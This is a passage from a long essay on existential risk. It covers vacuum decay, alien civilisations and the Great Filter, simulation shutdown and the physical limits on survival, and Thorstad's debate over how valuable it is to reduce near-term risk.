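| 100 | 11% | 1 in 270,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | Practically zero |

When the number of bubbles, N, is large, the share of settled galaxies that survive is about 12/N, while our own galaxy's chance of surviving falls exponentially with N. The share falls more slowly because of the galaxies at the frontier. A bubble that starts behind the settlers moves at the same speed as they do, so it never catches up. With a million bubbles, about one settled galaxy in 80,000 would survive, which could still be a very large number of worlds.

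Real settlers would travel more slowly than light, so the result depends on their head start over the decay bubbles. If each galaxy triggered decay a million years after it was settled, the frontier would have to expand at more than 99.99% of the speed of light to stay ahead. With a billion years, about 94% would be enough. Below these speeds, the bubbles overtake the frontier and the surviving share falls exponentially.

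Like Stone, the author concludes that humanity shouldn't let anyone settle space without rules. This conclusion doesn't depend on a precise probability. Even a 1% chance that decay can be triggered would justify finding out before independent civilisations spread beyond anyone's control. Stopping a bubble after it forms looks hopeless. Strumia speculates about holding one in place with intense beams on every side, but it would become hard to control while it was still smaller than an atom.

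### Why don't we see anyone?

The Milky Way contains more than 100 billion stars, and a civilisation with spacecraft travelling at a small fraction of the speed of light could cross it in a few million years. That is a short time compared with the galaxy's age of over ten billion years, yet astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. They call this puzzle the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

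Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that there is no puzzle once we account for how little we know. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying best guesses for factors such as how many stars have planets and how often life begins, but some of these guesses could be wrong by many powers of ten.

For example, suppose a galaxy has 10 billion suitable planets, and we give even odds to a civilisation arising on one planet in a million or on one in a million billion. The expected number of civilisations is 5,000, but there is still a 50% chance that the galaxy has no others. If we then see an empty sky, we can conclude only that the second possibility is probably right. Averaging hides the important case here, as it does with an unknown hazard rate.

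In an exchange quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Ord thinks it more likely than not that we are alone in the part of the universe we could ever affect, but quite plausible that we are not.

### Grabby aliens

Economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues think alien civilizations exist but are too far away for us to see. In a 2021 paper, they start by observing that humanity seems to have appeared very early. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years, so if advanced life requires several unlikely steps, most of it should appear far in the future, when life has had more time to complete them.

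This doesn't contradict Tegmark and Bostrom, who treat Earth as a latecomer. They compare it with planets that have formed so far, while Hanson compares humanity with all life that might ever arise.

Hanson argues that the later civilisations will never evolve, because some civilisations are "grabby": they expand quickly, transform the space they occupy and prevent anyone else from evolving there. They will eventually fill the universe, so a young civilisation like ours can appear only before they arrive. They must also expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, because we would probably have seen the regions they control if they were slower. At that speed, they arrive soon after the light that reveals them.

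Hanson and his colleagues estimate from these assumptions that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume. If humanity expands too, it should meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Tristan Cook's 2022 model also implies that an expanding humanity would eventually meet other civilisations, according to *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*.

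The argument depends on whether our early appearance needs an explanation. It is surprising if we treat humanity as a random sample from all civilisations, but that reasoning is as disputed here as in the doomsday argument. We may also not be especially early. Small stars often produce violent flares, and if their planets are mostly uninhabitable, advanced life has much less time to appear.

Even if Hanson is right, we are very unlikely to meet grabby aliens this century. If they were equally likely to arrive at any time in the next billion years, the chance would be 1 in 10 million. That figure is only as reliable as the model, but the timescale of hundreds of millions of years comes from the great distances between such civilisations, and modest changes to the assumptions wouldn't alter it much.

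Over longer periods, grabby aliens would limit how far humanity could expand, and a meeting might lead to war or a division of territory. They would also affect how much would be lost if humanity died out. The philosopher William MacAskill suggests that someone could reasonably give a 90% chance that other civilisations would settle the same stars if we didn't. If those civilisations were as good as ours, the expected loss from human extinction would be only about a tenth of what people usually assume. But nobody knows whether aliens would have lives worth living or values we could recognise. The possibility also wouldn't reassure people who care about humanity's own survival.

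### Hostile machines

Aliens could send self-replicating probes instead of coming themselves. The probes would use the materials in each planetary system to build copies of themselves and send those on to the next. A single civilisation could reach every star in the galaxy this way, and hostile probes might destroy any life they found.

Tegmark and Bostrom include "a hostile space-colonizing robot race" among the disasters covered by their limit, so the chance of such an attack in the next century would also be below about 1 in 11 million. The limit is less reliable here than for vacuum decay because it assumes a constant rate, and the danger from aliens could have grown as more civilisations appeared. It also assumes that disasters strike planets regardless of what people do. Machines programmed to attack only after detecting radio signals or spacecraft would have had nothing to detect from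 Earth until about a century ago, so the Earth's survival for billions of years before then would not be evidence against their existence.

We could reduce this risk by not broadcasting powerful messages to other stars, which would mean giving up very little. We probably can't hide completely, because Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen for about two billion years, and anyone looking for living planets could have noticed it long ago. That is mildly reassuring, since any machines built to destroy all life have had plenty of time to come.

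Aliens could also start vacuum decay, if it can be triggered. An experiment in another galaxy could then kill humanity even if it governed its settlements perfectly. The same limit of about one event per billion years applies, and there is the same doubt about whether the past rate will continue.

### Is the Great Filter behind us or ahead?

An older explanation of why we see no other civilisations is one Hanson proposed in the 1990s. He argued that between lifeless matter and a civilisation spreading across the stars, there must be at least one step that almost nothing gets past. He called this the Great Filter. It might be the origin of life, the first complex cells or the evolution of intelligence, all of which humanity has already passed. It might also be something that destroys nearly every civilisation at about our stage.

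If a filter lay ahead of us, stopping almost all civilisations at our level of technology from spreading through space, our own prospects would be very poor. Suppose that 10,000 civilisations in our galaxy had reached our level and none had spread. Someone who began by treating every success rate as equally likely should then give the next civilisation about a 1 in 10,000 chance of spreading.

We can't tell from the empty sky whether the filter is behind us or ahead, because both cases predict it, but other discoveries could help. Bostrom has argued that finding life on Mars would be a bad sign if it had begun there independently, since it would suggest that life starts easily. As an illustration, we might start with a 20% chance that the filter is ahead of us and an 80% chance that it was at the origin of life. If the chance of finding independent life on Mars were 50% in the first case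 and 1% in the second, finding it would raise the chance of a filter ahead from 20% to 93%. The real change would be smaller, because the filter could still lie between simple life and intelligence, so fossils of complex animals would be more worrying than microbes.

The self-indication assumption favours hypotheses under which more people are in our position. It removes one reason for expecting an early end but supplies another, because it makes a filter ahead of us more likely. If the early steps are easy, far more civilisations reach our stage, so under this assumption our existence is evidence that those steps are easy. But something later must then stop those civilisations from spreading. Katja Grace made this argument in 2010.

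However, few known dangers could act as a nearly universal filter. Asteroids and nuclear wars would miss some civilisations, or leave survivors who could rebuild. Machines that replaced their makers might spread across the galaxy, and we would then expect to see them. If *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* is right, uncertainty about the origin of life can explain why we see no other civilisations, without any filter ahead of us.

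The Great Filter is a possible reason to raise our estimates of the dangers already discussed, or of dangers nobody has thought of, rather than an additional danger with its own yearly risk. How far to raise them depends on disputed rules for reasoning about our own existence, so we can't use the argument to get a reliable number for this century. In practice, we would respond as we would to other unknown dangers, such as by introducing powerful technologies more carefully and maintaining isolated groups of people who could survive a disaster.

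### If the universe is a simulation

In 2003, Bostrom argued that at least one of three claims is probably true. The claims are that almost all civilisations die out before they can simulate large numbers of conscious people, that almost none of those that survive choose to do so, and that we are almost certainly living in a simulation. If we are in a simulation, whoever runs it could end it at any time.

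Nobody can give a useful probability for a simulation shutdown in the next century. Humanity's record of survival lets us put an upper limit on the risk from natural dangers, but not on the risk of a shutdown, because a simulation might have started last week with false memories and ready-made fossils. Tegmark and Bostrom's argument fails here for the same reason. We also know nothing about the equipment, budget or purpose of whoever is running the simulation.

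It is also unclear what anyone should do about a possible shutdown. The simulators might lose interest if our history became dull, so perhaps we should make it exciting. They might also stop the program if we settled the galaxy or ran many simulations of our own, because either could use too much computing power. Or they might be studying how civilisations handle existential risk and stop when they had their answer, whether we succeeded or failed. For almost any action that might postpone a shutdown, there is an equally plausible story in which it hastens one. Until evidence favours one of these stories, the possibility of a shutdown gives no reason to choose one policy over another.

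## Does physics allow survival without end?

Even a civilisation that avoided every catastrophe would eventually face the ageing of the Sun, the death of the stars and the expansion of the universe. Migration and engineering could delay the effects of most of these changes. Physicists disagree about whether life could outlast all of them, but it probably can't if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating as the standard theory predicts. Humanity could still be safe in a weaker sense, by lasting as long as physics allows.

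### The Sun, the stars and other galaxies

The Sun grows slowly brighter as it ages, and in roughly a billion years it will probably make the Earth too hot for people, long before it becomes a red giant. In a model described in *Habitability of Super-Earth Planets around Other Suns* (2008), the red giant reaches its greatest size about 7.6 billion years from now, when it is 256 times as wide as the Sun is today and swallows the Earth. In another model, from *Population synthesis of exoplanets accounting for orbital variations due to stellar evolution* (2023), the Sun loses so much mass that the Earth escapes to almost twice its present distance.

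Other stars will shine for much longer. In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) estimated that even the longest-lived small stars will run out of hydrogen and cool within about 100 trillion years. That is a hundred times the trillion years in Aird's example.

Meanwhile, most other galaxies will move out of reach. The universe's expansion is speeding up, and physicists call whatever drives this "dark energy". In the standard theory, its density never changes. Krauss and Starkman (2000) calculate in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that nothing we send today can then ever reach an object more than about 18 billion light years away. Expansion keeps carrying galaxies past that distance. By their calculation, a galaxy now a billion light years away will cross it in about 50 billion years, and the nearest galaxies that gravity doesn't hold to ours in about 150 billion.

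| Limit | Years from now | What could postpone it |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable | About 1 billion | Shading the Earth or moving elsewhere |
| The Sun becomes a red giant | About 7.6 billion | Settling other stars |
| The last reachable galaxies outside our own group move out of reach | About 150 billion | Nothing known, though people could travel there or collect material sooner |
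| The last small stars go cold | About 100 trillion | Saving hydrogen to use slowly, or drawing energy from black holes |
| Energy runs out for beings who use it as fast as we do | More than 10⁵⁰ | Thinking more slowly |

The last figure comes from Krauss and Starkman, who warn that matter might not last that long. Some theories predict that protons, which are part of every atom, eventually decay.

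### Thinking more slowly to last forever

Dyson argued that life could continue forever on a finite supply of energy. He assumed that protons don't decay and that the universe would keep expanding forever, but at a gradually slowing rate. Two decades later, astronomers discovered that the expansion was accelerating.

His argument assumes that consciousness depends on how matter is arranged, not on what kind of matter it is. If so, minds could move into bodies better suited to the cold, such as computers or clouds of electrically charged dust. If minds instead need flesh and blood, they need warmth and will die when the fuel runs out.

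Dyson then proposed that a suitably built copy of a creature, running at half the temperature, would have the same thoughts at half the speed and use half as much energy on each one. It would therefore need only a quarter of the power. In general, the rate of thinking is proportional to temperature, and power is proportional to temperature squared.

If the temperature falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the age of the universe, the total number of thoughts grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which has no limit. The total energy used grows like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which has a finite limit. An earlier section used the same two sums to separate hazard rates that fall too slowly from those that fall fast enough.

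This isn't enough, because a creature must also get rid of its waste heat. The most heat it can radiate is proportional to the cube of its temperature, so as it cools, this maximum falls faster than the heat it produces. On Dyson's figures, a society as complex as present-day humanity could not run continuously below about 10⁻²¹ degrees above absolute zero. Once it can't get any colder, it can't keep reducing its power use, so its energy eventually runs out.

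Dyson's solution was for the society to hibernate for longer and longer periods while its radiators kept working. In his example, its temperature and the fraction of time it spends awake both fall in proportion to t^(−3/8). The average rate of thinking is then proportional to t^(−3/4), so the total amount of thinking is still infinite, but average power is proportional to t^(−9/8), so total energy use is finite. He calculated that a society as complex as ours could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

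Life would become very slow. When the universe is 10,000 times its present age, shortly after the last stars have cooled, the society would be at about −264°C. It would be awake 3% of the time and think at 3% of its present speed while awake, so it would need a thousand years to do as much thinking as it now does in one.

The society's memory would also fill up, because digital memory needs atoms and the supply is finite. Dyson suggested storing information in quantities such as the angle between two stars, which the society could measure more and more precisely as the universe expanded. This memory could grow without limit, but only as the logarithm of time. He acknowledged that his scaling rule was purely theoretical and that he had no design for a creature that could live this way.

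### Why acceleration is a problem

Krauss and Starkman's most serious objection is that a universe with constant dark energy never cools completely. Faint radiation fills it at a fixed temperature of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. A creature can't stay colder than this without using energy for refrigeration, so each thought uses some minimum amount of energy. The amount of energy within reach is finite, so the number of thoughts must be finite too.

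If nothing else failed first, a society following Dyson's example would take about 10⁹⁶ years to cool to the temperature at which this limit matters. By then it would have had about 10³² years' worth of thoughts at today's speed.

Krauss and Starkman think hibernation would fail even without constant dark energy. Sleepers need an alarm clock, and any clock made from a limited number of parts will eventually break, with nobody awake to repair it. Backup clocks could postpone this for a very long time. But as with backup settlements, lasting forever would require endlessly adding copies, which a finite supply of matter doesn't allow.

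Their last objection comes from quantum mechanics. A finite system has gaps between its possible energy levels. Once it is cold enough, it no longer has the energy to cross the smallest gap, so it freezes in one state and can't process information.

In *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson (2001) replied that this last objection is right about digital life but not about analog life. A digital computer uses states separated by fixed gaps. An intelligent dust cloud could instead store information in the continuously varying positions and motions of its grains. If the cloud expanded as it cooled, the number of states available to each grain would keep growing, and there would be no fixed gap.

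The reply doesn't deal with the minimum temperature, which would affect a dust cloud as much as a computer. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), citing a later work by Dyson, says that his plan fails if the expansion keeps accelerating.

However, the temperature has a fixed minimum only if dark energy stays constant. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (Freese and Kinney, 2002) shows that if dark energy steadily weakens, the background radiation can cool in proportion to 1/t. That is faster than a hibernating society needs to cool, so the plan could work despite the accelerating expansion. Freese and Kinney also suggest that lower energy levels would keep becoming available in such a universe, which would answer the quantum objection, but they call this speculative.

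Matter would still be limited, and Freese and Kinney think memory would be too. They conclude that life might continue forever, but no individual could. Their calculation also doesn't solve the problem of the broken alarm clock.

### Is dark energy weakening?

There is some evidence that dark energy is weakening. Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* (2025) describes the largest three-dimensional map of the universe so far, which researchers used to trace dark energy's effect over the past 11 billion years. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mysterious Dark Energy Might Be Weakening* reports that the chance of a fluke was about 1 in 50,000 at best, which falls short of the usual standard for a discovery in physics.

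Results from 2026 are mixed on whether dark energy is changing. Lea's *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (2026) reports that a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars adds to the evidence for change. But Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) notes that another result has moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy.

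Dark energy that changes over time could also be bad for survival. Space Daily's *After two decades in which standard cosmology favoured endless expansion* (2026) describes a model in which the expansion stops in 11 billion years and the universe collapses in a "Big Crunch" about 20 billion years from now. Live Science's *The universe may end trillions of years sooner than we thought* gives 33 billion years from now, but that seems to be the universe's total lifespan in the model. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) calls a Big Crunch a remote possibility.

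Dyson found no good way to survive the collapse of the universe. Minds could think faster as it heated up, but even with an infinite supply of energy, they would have only a finite number of thoughts. Hiding deep underground would gain them a few million years.

### An end that isn't a catastrophe

If physics sets a limit on survival that nobody can postpone, reaching it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost nothing it could have kept. We can therefore reasonably call humanity safe if it is very likely to last until that limit.

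Limits that people can postpone are different. If everyone were still on Earth when the Sun made it uninhabitable, humanity would die of natural causes, but this would be an existential catastrophe because it would lose trillions of years it could have had by leaving.

As an earlier section explained, a low enough constant hazard rate is enough if the future has an end. The table shows how low that rate must be for several of the limits above.

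| How long humanity has to last | Constant yearly risk that gives a 99% chance | Constant yearly risk that gives a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years, while the Earth is habitable | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 20 billion years, until a possible Big Crunch | 1 in 2 trillion | 1 in 29 billion |
| 100 trillion years, until the last stars go cold | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in 140 trillion |
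| 10⁵⁰ years, while there is energy for beings like us | 1 in 10⁵² | 1 in 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ |

These are extremely low risks. Even the target of 1 in 100 billion per year is about 115,000 times lower than the 1 in 870,000 that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered a probable upper limit on natural risk.

A finite period also makes some declining risks acceptable. Suppose the risk is 0.1% in the first century and 0.1%/n in the nth century. An earlier section showed that this decline is too slow for humanity to survive forever. But humanity would have a 97% chance of lasting 100 trillion years and an 89% chance of lasting 10⁵⁰ years. If the risk started at 1 in 6 and fell in the same way, the chance of lasting 100 trillion years would be only 0.9%. Over a finite period, the size of the early risk can matter much more than whether the risk would eventually fall fast enough for survival without end.

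A survival record helps even less here than in judging whether the time of perils has ended. A civilisation would need a record of about 230 billion years to confirm the 99% target for a billion years. It would have to base its confidence on understanding the dangers and testing its defences against them.

If weakening dark energy did allow life to continue forever, the cumulative risk would again have to be finite for life to have any chance of doing so. Slower thinking would increase the risk per year of experience, because it wouldn't reduce the risk per calendar year from dangers such as vacuum decay. In the example above, people have one year's worth of thoughts every thousand years, so they would face a thousand years of risk for each year they experienced.

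## Is it worth reducing near-term risk if lasting safety is out of reach?

Reducing this century's risk can save people alive today and give humanity more time, even if catastrophe is certain in the end. But if the risk stays high in every later century, the extra time is short. Thorstad uses this point to challenge the view that preventing existential catastrophe is vastly more important than anything else people could do.

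### If the risk never falls

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* credits the basic model to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and Thorstad develops it further in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose that each century humanity survives has value v, the risk is r in every century, and nothing of value happens after a catastrophe. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

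At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If it survives, it gains this century's value, v, plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The expected gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v

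The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether that risk is 20% or 2%. Even removing it completely is worth only one century.

In this model, halving this century's risk is equally valuable whether the risk is high or low, although most people would expect prevention to be more valuable when the danger is greater. When the risk is as high as 20%, halving it saves humanity more often, but the future it saves is shorter because the same risk returns in the next century. These two effects balance exactly.

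If people lower the risk by a fixed number of percentage points instead, their work is less valuable when the risk is higher. Lowering the risk by one point is worth half a century when the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

Longer-lasting measures help less than one might hope. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century is worth about 0.56 centuries. Cutting it by nine-tenths in every century would be an extraordinary achievement, and would be worth 45 centuries.

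The result changes if later centuries are more valuable than this one, perhaps because more people are alive or their lives are better. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like this one.

| Value of the nth century | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows in proportion to n | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
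| Grows in proportion to n² | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Grows in proportion to n³ | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

The last row could describe a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a steady speed, since the volume it occupies grows as the cube of time. Growth makes prevention more valuable at every level of risk, but much more so when the risk is low. Thorstad also points out that the expansion would have to begin soon, because a civilisation facing a 20% risk per century probably won't last long enough to benefit from a late start.

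### If the danger passes

The time of perils hypothesis changes the calculation much more. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for N centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to a lower level s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which cannot exceed one century. The second is the gain afterwards, which can be enormous if s is very small and humanity has a reasonable chance of surviving the dangerous period. The table shows the total, in centuries, for a cut of one-tenth.

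| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.01% | Later risk of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 160 | 16,000 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 27 | 2,700 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 3 | 290 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

*High risk, low reward* compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving, because a long life may follow. If it lasts a year, the person has practically no chance of surviving it and would do better to enjoy the time that remains.

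High risk today can make prevention more valuable if the danger is short-lived. When the later risk is tiny, almost all the value comes from the second part of the formula, which is greatest when r = 1/N. If the danger lasts five centuries, a given percentage cut is worth most when the risk is 20% per century. Thorstad's claim that pessimism weakens the case for prevention holds if the danger is permanent or lasts very long, but not if it will end within a few centuries.

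### Mistakes in the arithmetic

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argues that well-known estimates make prevention look far more valuable than it is. One of his examples is a 2013 paper in which Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁶ future lives, so Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point was worth at least as much as saving 100 million people.

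This is correct only if the reduction applies to the total risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to be below about 1 in 540,000 per century. The same reduction in this century's risk alone would add about 60 lives on average if the risk otherwise stayed at 1 in 6 per century.

Treating one danger as the only one is also a mistake. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. In their most favourable case, the programme would cost 12.5 cents for each year of life saved.

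Thorstad repeats this calculation with a total risk of 20% per century, and the programme's cost per year of life rises to $50. If the programme reduces risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250. He estimates that the best global health charities cost about $100 per year of life, so the programme goes from 800 times as cost-effective as those charities to less than half as cost-effective.

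Thorstad's last objection is that people may not fill the space available to them. Birth rates are falling in most countries, and the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if women eventually average 1.66 children, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. But a population that shrank to zero would itself be an existential catastrophe, so the projected decline is more another danger to prevent than a reason to care less about the future. The projection also assumes that birth rates will stay low for many centuries, which nobody can predict with confidence.

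These corrections affect how hard lasting safety is to achieve, as well as how much it is worth. Thorstad describes achieving lasting safety as a coordination problem between generations, none of which can force the next to be careful. If this generation runs a 1 in 10 risk and humanity wants an average of 1 in a million per generation, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk.

### Other ways the risk might change

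Risk needn't stay constant or fall once and for all. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán combines four paths for risk with five paths for the value of the future. The table shows some of the results for a measure that reduces risk by 0.01% of its current level for five years. The unit is the value of one year of the world as it is today.

| Path of the risk | Value stays the same | Value grows as the square of time | Value grows as the cube of time |
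|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.34 |
| Falls exponentially | 0.0005 | 0.033 | 0.56 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 182 | 54,600 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.007 | 147 | 44,100 |

The smallest value is about four hours, and the largest is longer than the history of farming. In these examples, a second dangerous period reduces the value of prevention by only about a fifth. The case for acting now can therefore hold even if one more great danger lies ahead, but it is much weaker if dangerous periods keep coming.

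The results also depend on how long a measure works. In the time of perils case with constant value, a measure that lasts 50 years is worth ten times as much as one that lasts five, but one that lasts 500 years is worth only slightly more than twice as much as one that lasts 50. Muñoz Morán thinks few measures could both reduce risk greatly and last more than 50 years. If other people would have taken the same step a few years later, the benefit of acting first lasts only until then.

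Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, a summary of this work, emphasises that the value of prevention is finite in all 20 combinations, and concludes that a minuscule credence in one of them can't outweigh the rest. That is true if the credence is small enough, but the values differ so much that even quite a small credence still matters. If someone gave a 1 in 1,000 chance to the time of perils with cubic growth, and otherwise expected constant risk and value, almost all the value of prevention would come from that unlikely case.

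Reducing near-term risk may even have infinite value. Muñoz Morán proves that the value is finite if the risk settles above zero, but notes that the proof fails if the risk falls exponentially to zero. Humanity would then have some chance of lasting forever, and any reduction in today's risk would have infinite expected value if each later century were worth as much as this one. Physics may rule out lasting forever, and philosophers don't agree on how to make decisions when infinite values are possible.

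### Betting on a small chance of safety

The main reply to Thorstad is that prevention can be extremely valuable even if lasting safety is unlikely. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to the most hopeful case in the table above, in which the danger lasts one century and the later risk is one in a million. They give a 99% chance to a risk of 20% per century forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth

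0.01 × 20,000 + 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 200 centuries

Almost all of this comes from the 1% chance. The hopeful case contributes more than the pessimistic one if its probability is above about 1 in 200,000, or about 1 in 2,900 if the danger lasts 20 centuries. Shulman's estimate of the chance of reaching a robustly safe state, above 50%, is far higher than either threshold.

Thorstad accepts that even a very small credence in a short time of perils can make prevention enormously valuable. But he wants an argument for that credence. Without one, he thinks such a specific prediction about future risk might deserve odds of less than one in a million.

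He adds that it matters which version of the hypothesis people believe. Risk might fall for a while, then rise again whenever someone invents a new weapon or a reckless leader takes power. Suppose it falls to one in a million after this century but returns to 20% for one century in every hundred. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 10 centuries instead of 20,000.

Thorstad doesn't expect doubt about lasting safety to outweigh the case for far-future work by itself. If that work initially looks 10¹⁵ times better than work for people today, a 1 in 100,000 credence in lasting safety reduces the advantage to a factor of 10¹⁰. Doubts about whether the future will be good, or about the moral theory behind the comparison, reduce it further, and enough of these doubts together could eliminate it.

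Odds of one in a million seem too low, because anyone who accepts them must be nearly certain that no defence, institution or technology will ever make humanity safe. But the flare-up example shows that someone can have a moderate credence in safety for a few thousand years without having the same credence in safety for a hundred million.

Some people also object to basing decisions on small probabilities. Rethink Priorities suggests that anyone relying only on AI to end the time of perils may have to act on a probability below 1%. The chance that a particular project secures lasting safety is smaller still. If a project reduces risk by 0.1 percentage points, and survival has a 1% chance of leading to lasting safety, the project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of securing it.

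### People alive now

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a cost-benefit case for prevention that doesn't depend on humanity having a vast future. They estimate that spending $400 billion over ten years could reduce existential risk in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, a reduction of 0.1 points saves 8 million lives on average, at $50,000 each. If those people have 40 years left to live, the cost is $1,250 per year of life.

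According to Thorstad, many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so the programme would easily pass their usual tests. It might be worthwhile even if one large country paid the full cost and counted only the benefits to its own citizens. For the United States, with about 340 million people, the cost would be roughly $29,000 per year of life.

On these figures, the programme is still more than ten times as expensive as the best global health charities. People who want to help as many of those alive today as possible should therefore fund the charities first, unless they can find cheaper ways to reduce risk. Rethink Priorities is more optimistic. It suggests that work on existential risk may be about as cost-effective as global health work, even counting only the next few generations.

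Here, cutting today's risk by a given percentage is worth more when the risk is higher. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would save 160 million people on average, while cutting a 2% risk by a tenth would save 16 million. The case for reducing near-term risk is therefore strongest for people who think the present danger is high, whatever they expect later. It would be a tenth as strong if the risk were a tenth of Shulman and Thornley's estimate and the same spending reduced it by the same percentage.

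*High risk, low reward* allows that the benefits to living people alone may justify some efforts. But this reasoning supports only some kinds of prevention. Better vaccines would protect almost everyone, whereas a sealed shelter for a thousand people might save humanity's future but would do nothing for the rest of the population.

### Surviving long enough to face later dangers

Humanity can't deal with a danger in the year 3000 unless it survives until then. If people cut this century's risk from 20% to 18%, the chance of surviving the century rises from 80% to 82%. The chance of reaching any later date rises by the same proportion, 2.5%, whatever the later risks are. But if the chance of lasting a million years was one in a billion, it would still be about one in a billion.

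Reducing this century's risk can also do a lot of good without lasting safety. Suppose the risk falls to 1% per century after this century and stays there, so that humanity will eventually suffer a catastrophe. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would still add two centuries of human life on average. At the recent rate of about 140 million births a year, that is 28 billion people, more than three times the number alive today.

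### Survival or a better future?

People who care about the distant future can try to make humanity's survival more likely, or to make the future better if humanity survives. William MacAskill discusses the second goal in *Better Futures* (2025). Bostrom had proposed a simpler rule, Maxipok, under which people should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against Maxipok with an example in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government could remove the danger, but it would reduce cultural diversity and increase control over citizens, permanently making the future 5% less valuable. Humanity can expect 99% of the future's full value without the government and 95% with it. Following Maxipok would still mean choosing the government, because it removes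 the risk of extinction.

The example depends on the danger lasting for only one century. If the 1% risk returned in every century, the government would be the better choice for any future of ten centuries or more.

Maxipok would be a good rule if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or almost worthless, because there would then be little to gain except by avoiding the worthless ones. Forethought considers several reasons to believe this and rejects them:

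- **Societies might converge on what is best.** Any reasonably good civilisation might eventually discover the right values and act on them. But a permanent dictator might not care what was right, or might avoid hearing arguments that could change his mind.
- **There might be a limit to how good the future can be.** A hundred billion free and happy people might already be close to it. But there seems to be no similar limit to how bad the future can be, so preventing enormous suffering could still matter a great deal.
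- **The best use of resources might be far better than any other.** Forethought is undecided about this. Even if it is true, different groups could control different parts of space, and only some might use their share well. The future could then have any value in between.

Cutting near-term risk from 20% to 18% increases the expected value of the future by 2.5%, as much as making every future century 2.5% better. This is true whether humanity lasts for five centuries or a million, provided the improvement lasts as long as humanity does. The prospect of lasting safety therefore doesn't favour either reducing near-term risk or improving future centuries.

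That condition is hard to meet. In a long future, survival is worth much more than an improvement that fades after ten centuries. But there is less to gain from reducing this century's risk when that risk is low. If the risk is 1%, eliminating it is worth about as much as making the future permanently 1% better.

### Which distant dangers can people influence today?

Work on most distant dangers can wait. Later generations will know far more about how to respond to the brightening Sun, and nobody knows how to prevent natural vacuum decay. Working on either today would probably change nothing, because the effects would disappear or other people would do the same work in time.

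Institutions could in principle reduce existential risk for much longer, but *High risk, low reward* expresses doubt that organisations founded today, or their successors, will still be working to reduce it in millions of years. The exception would be the kind of permanent institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AI could make possible.

For that reason, Forethought wants people who care about the far future to pay attention to decisions that could become permanent this century. These include who controls advanced AI, whether to create a permanent world government, what rights digital minds should have, and who may own resources in space. It suggests postponing some of these decisions, for example with a temporary ban on claiming resources beyond Earth. Major treaties could also be written to expire unless governments renew them.

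Early action might also matter for the rules discussed earlier for settling other stars. But the first interstellar ships may be centuries away, so for now it would be enough to prevent anyone from making an irreversible claim, or from launching settlers before governments have agreed on how to supervise them.
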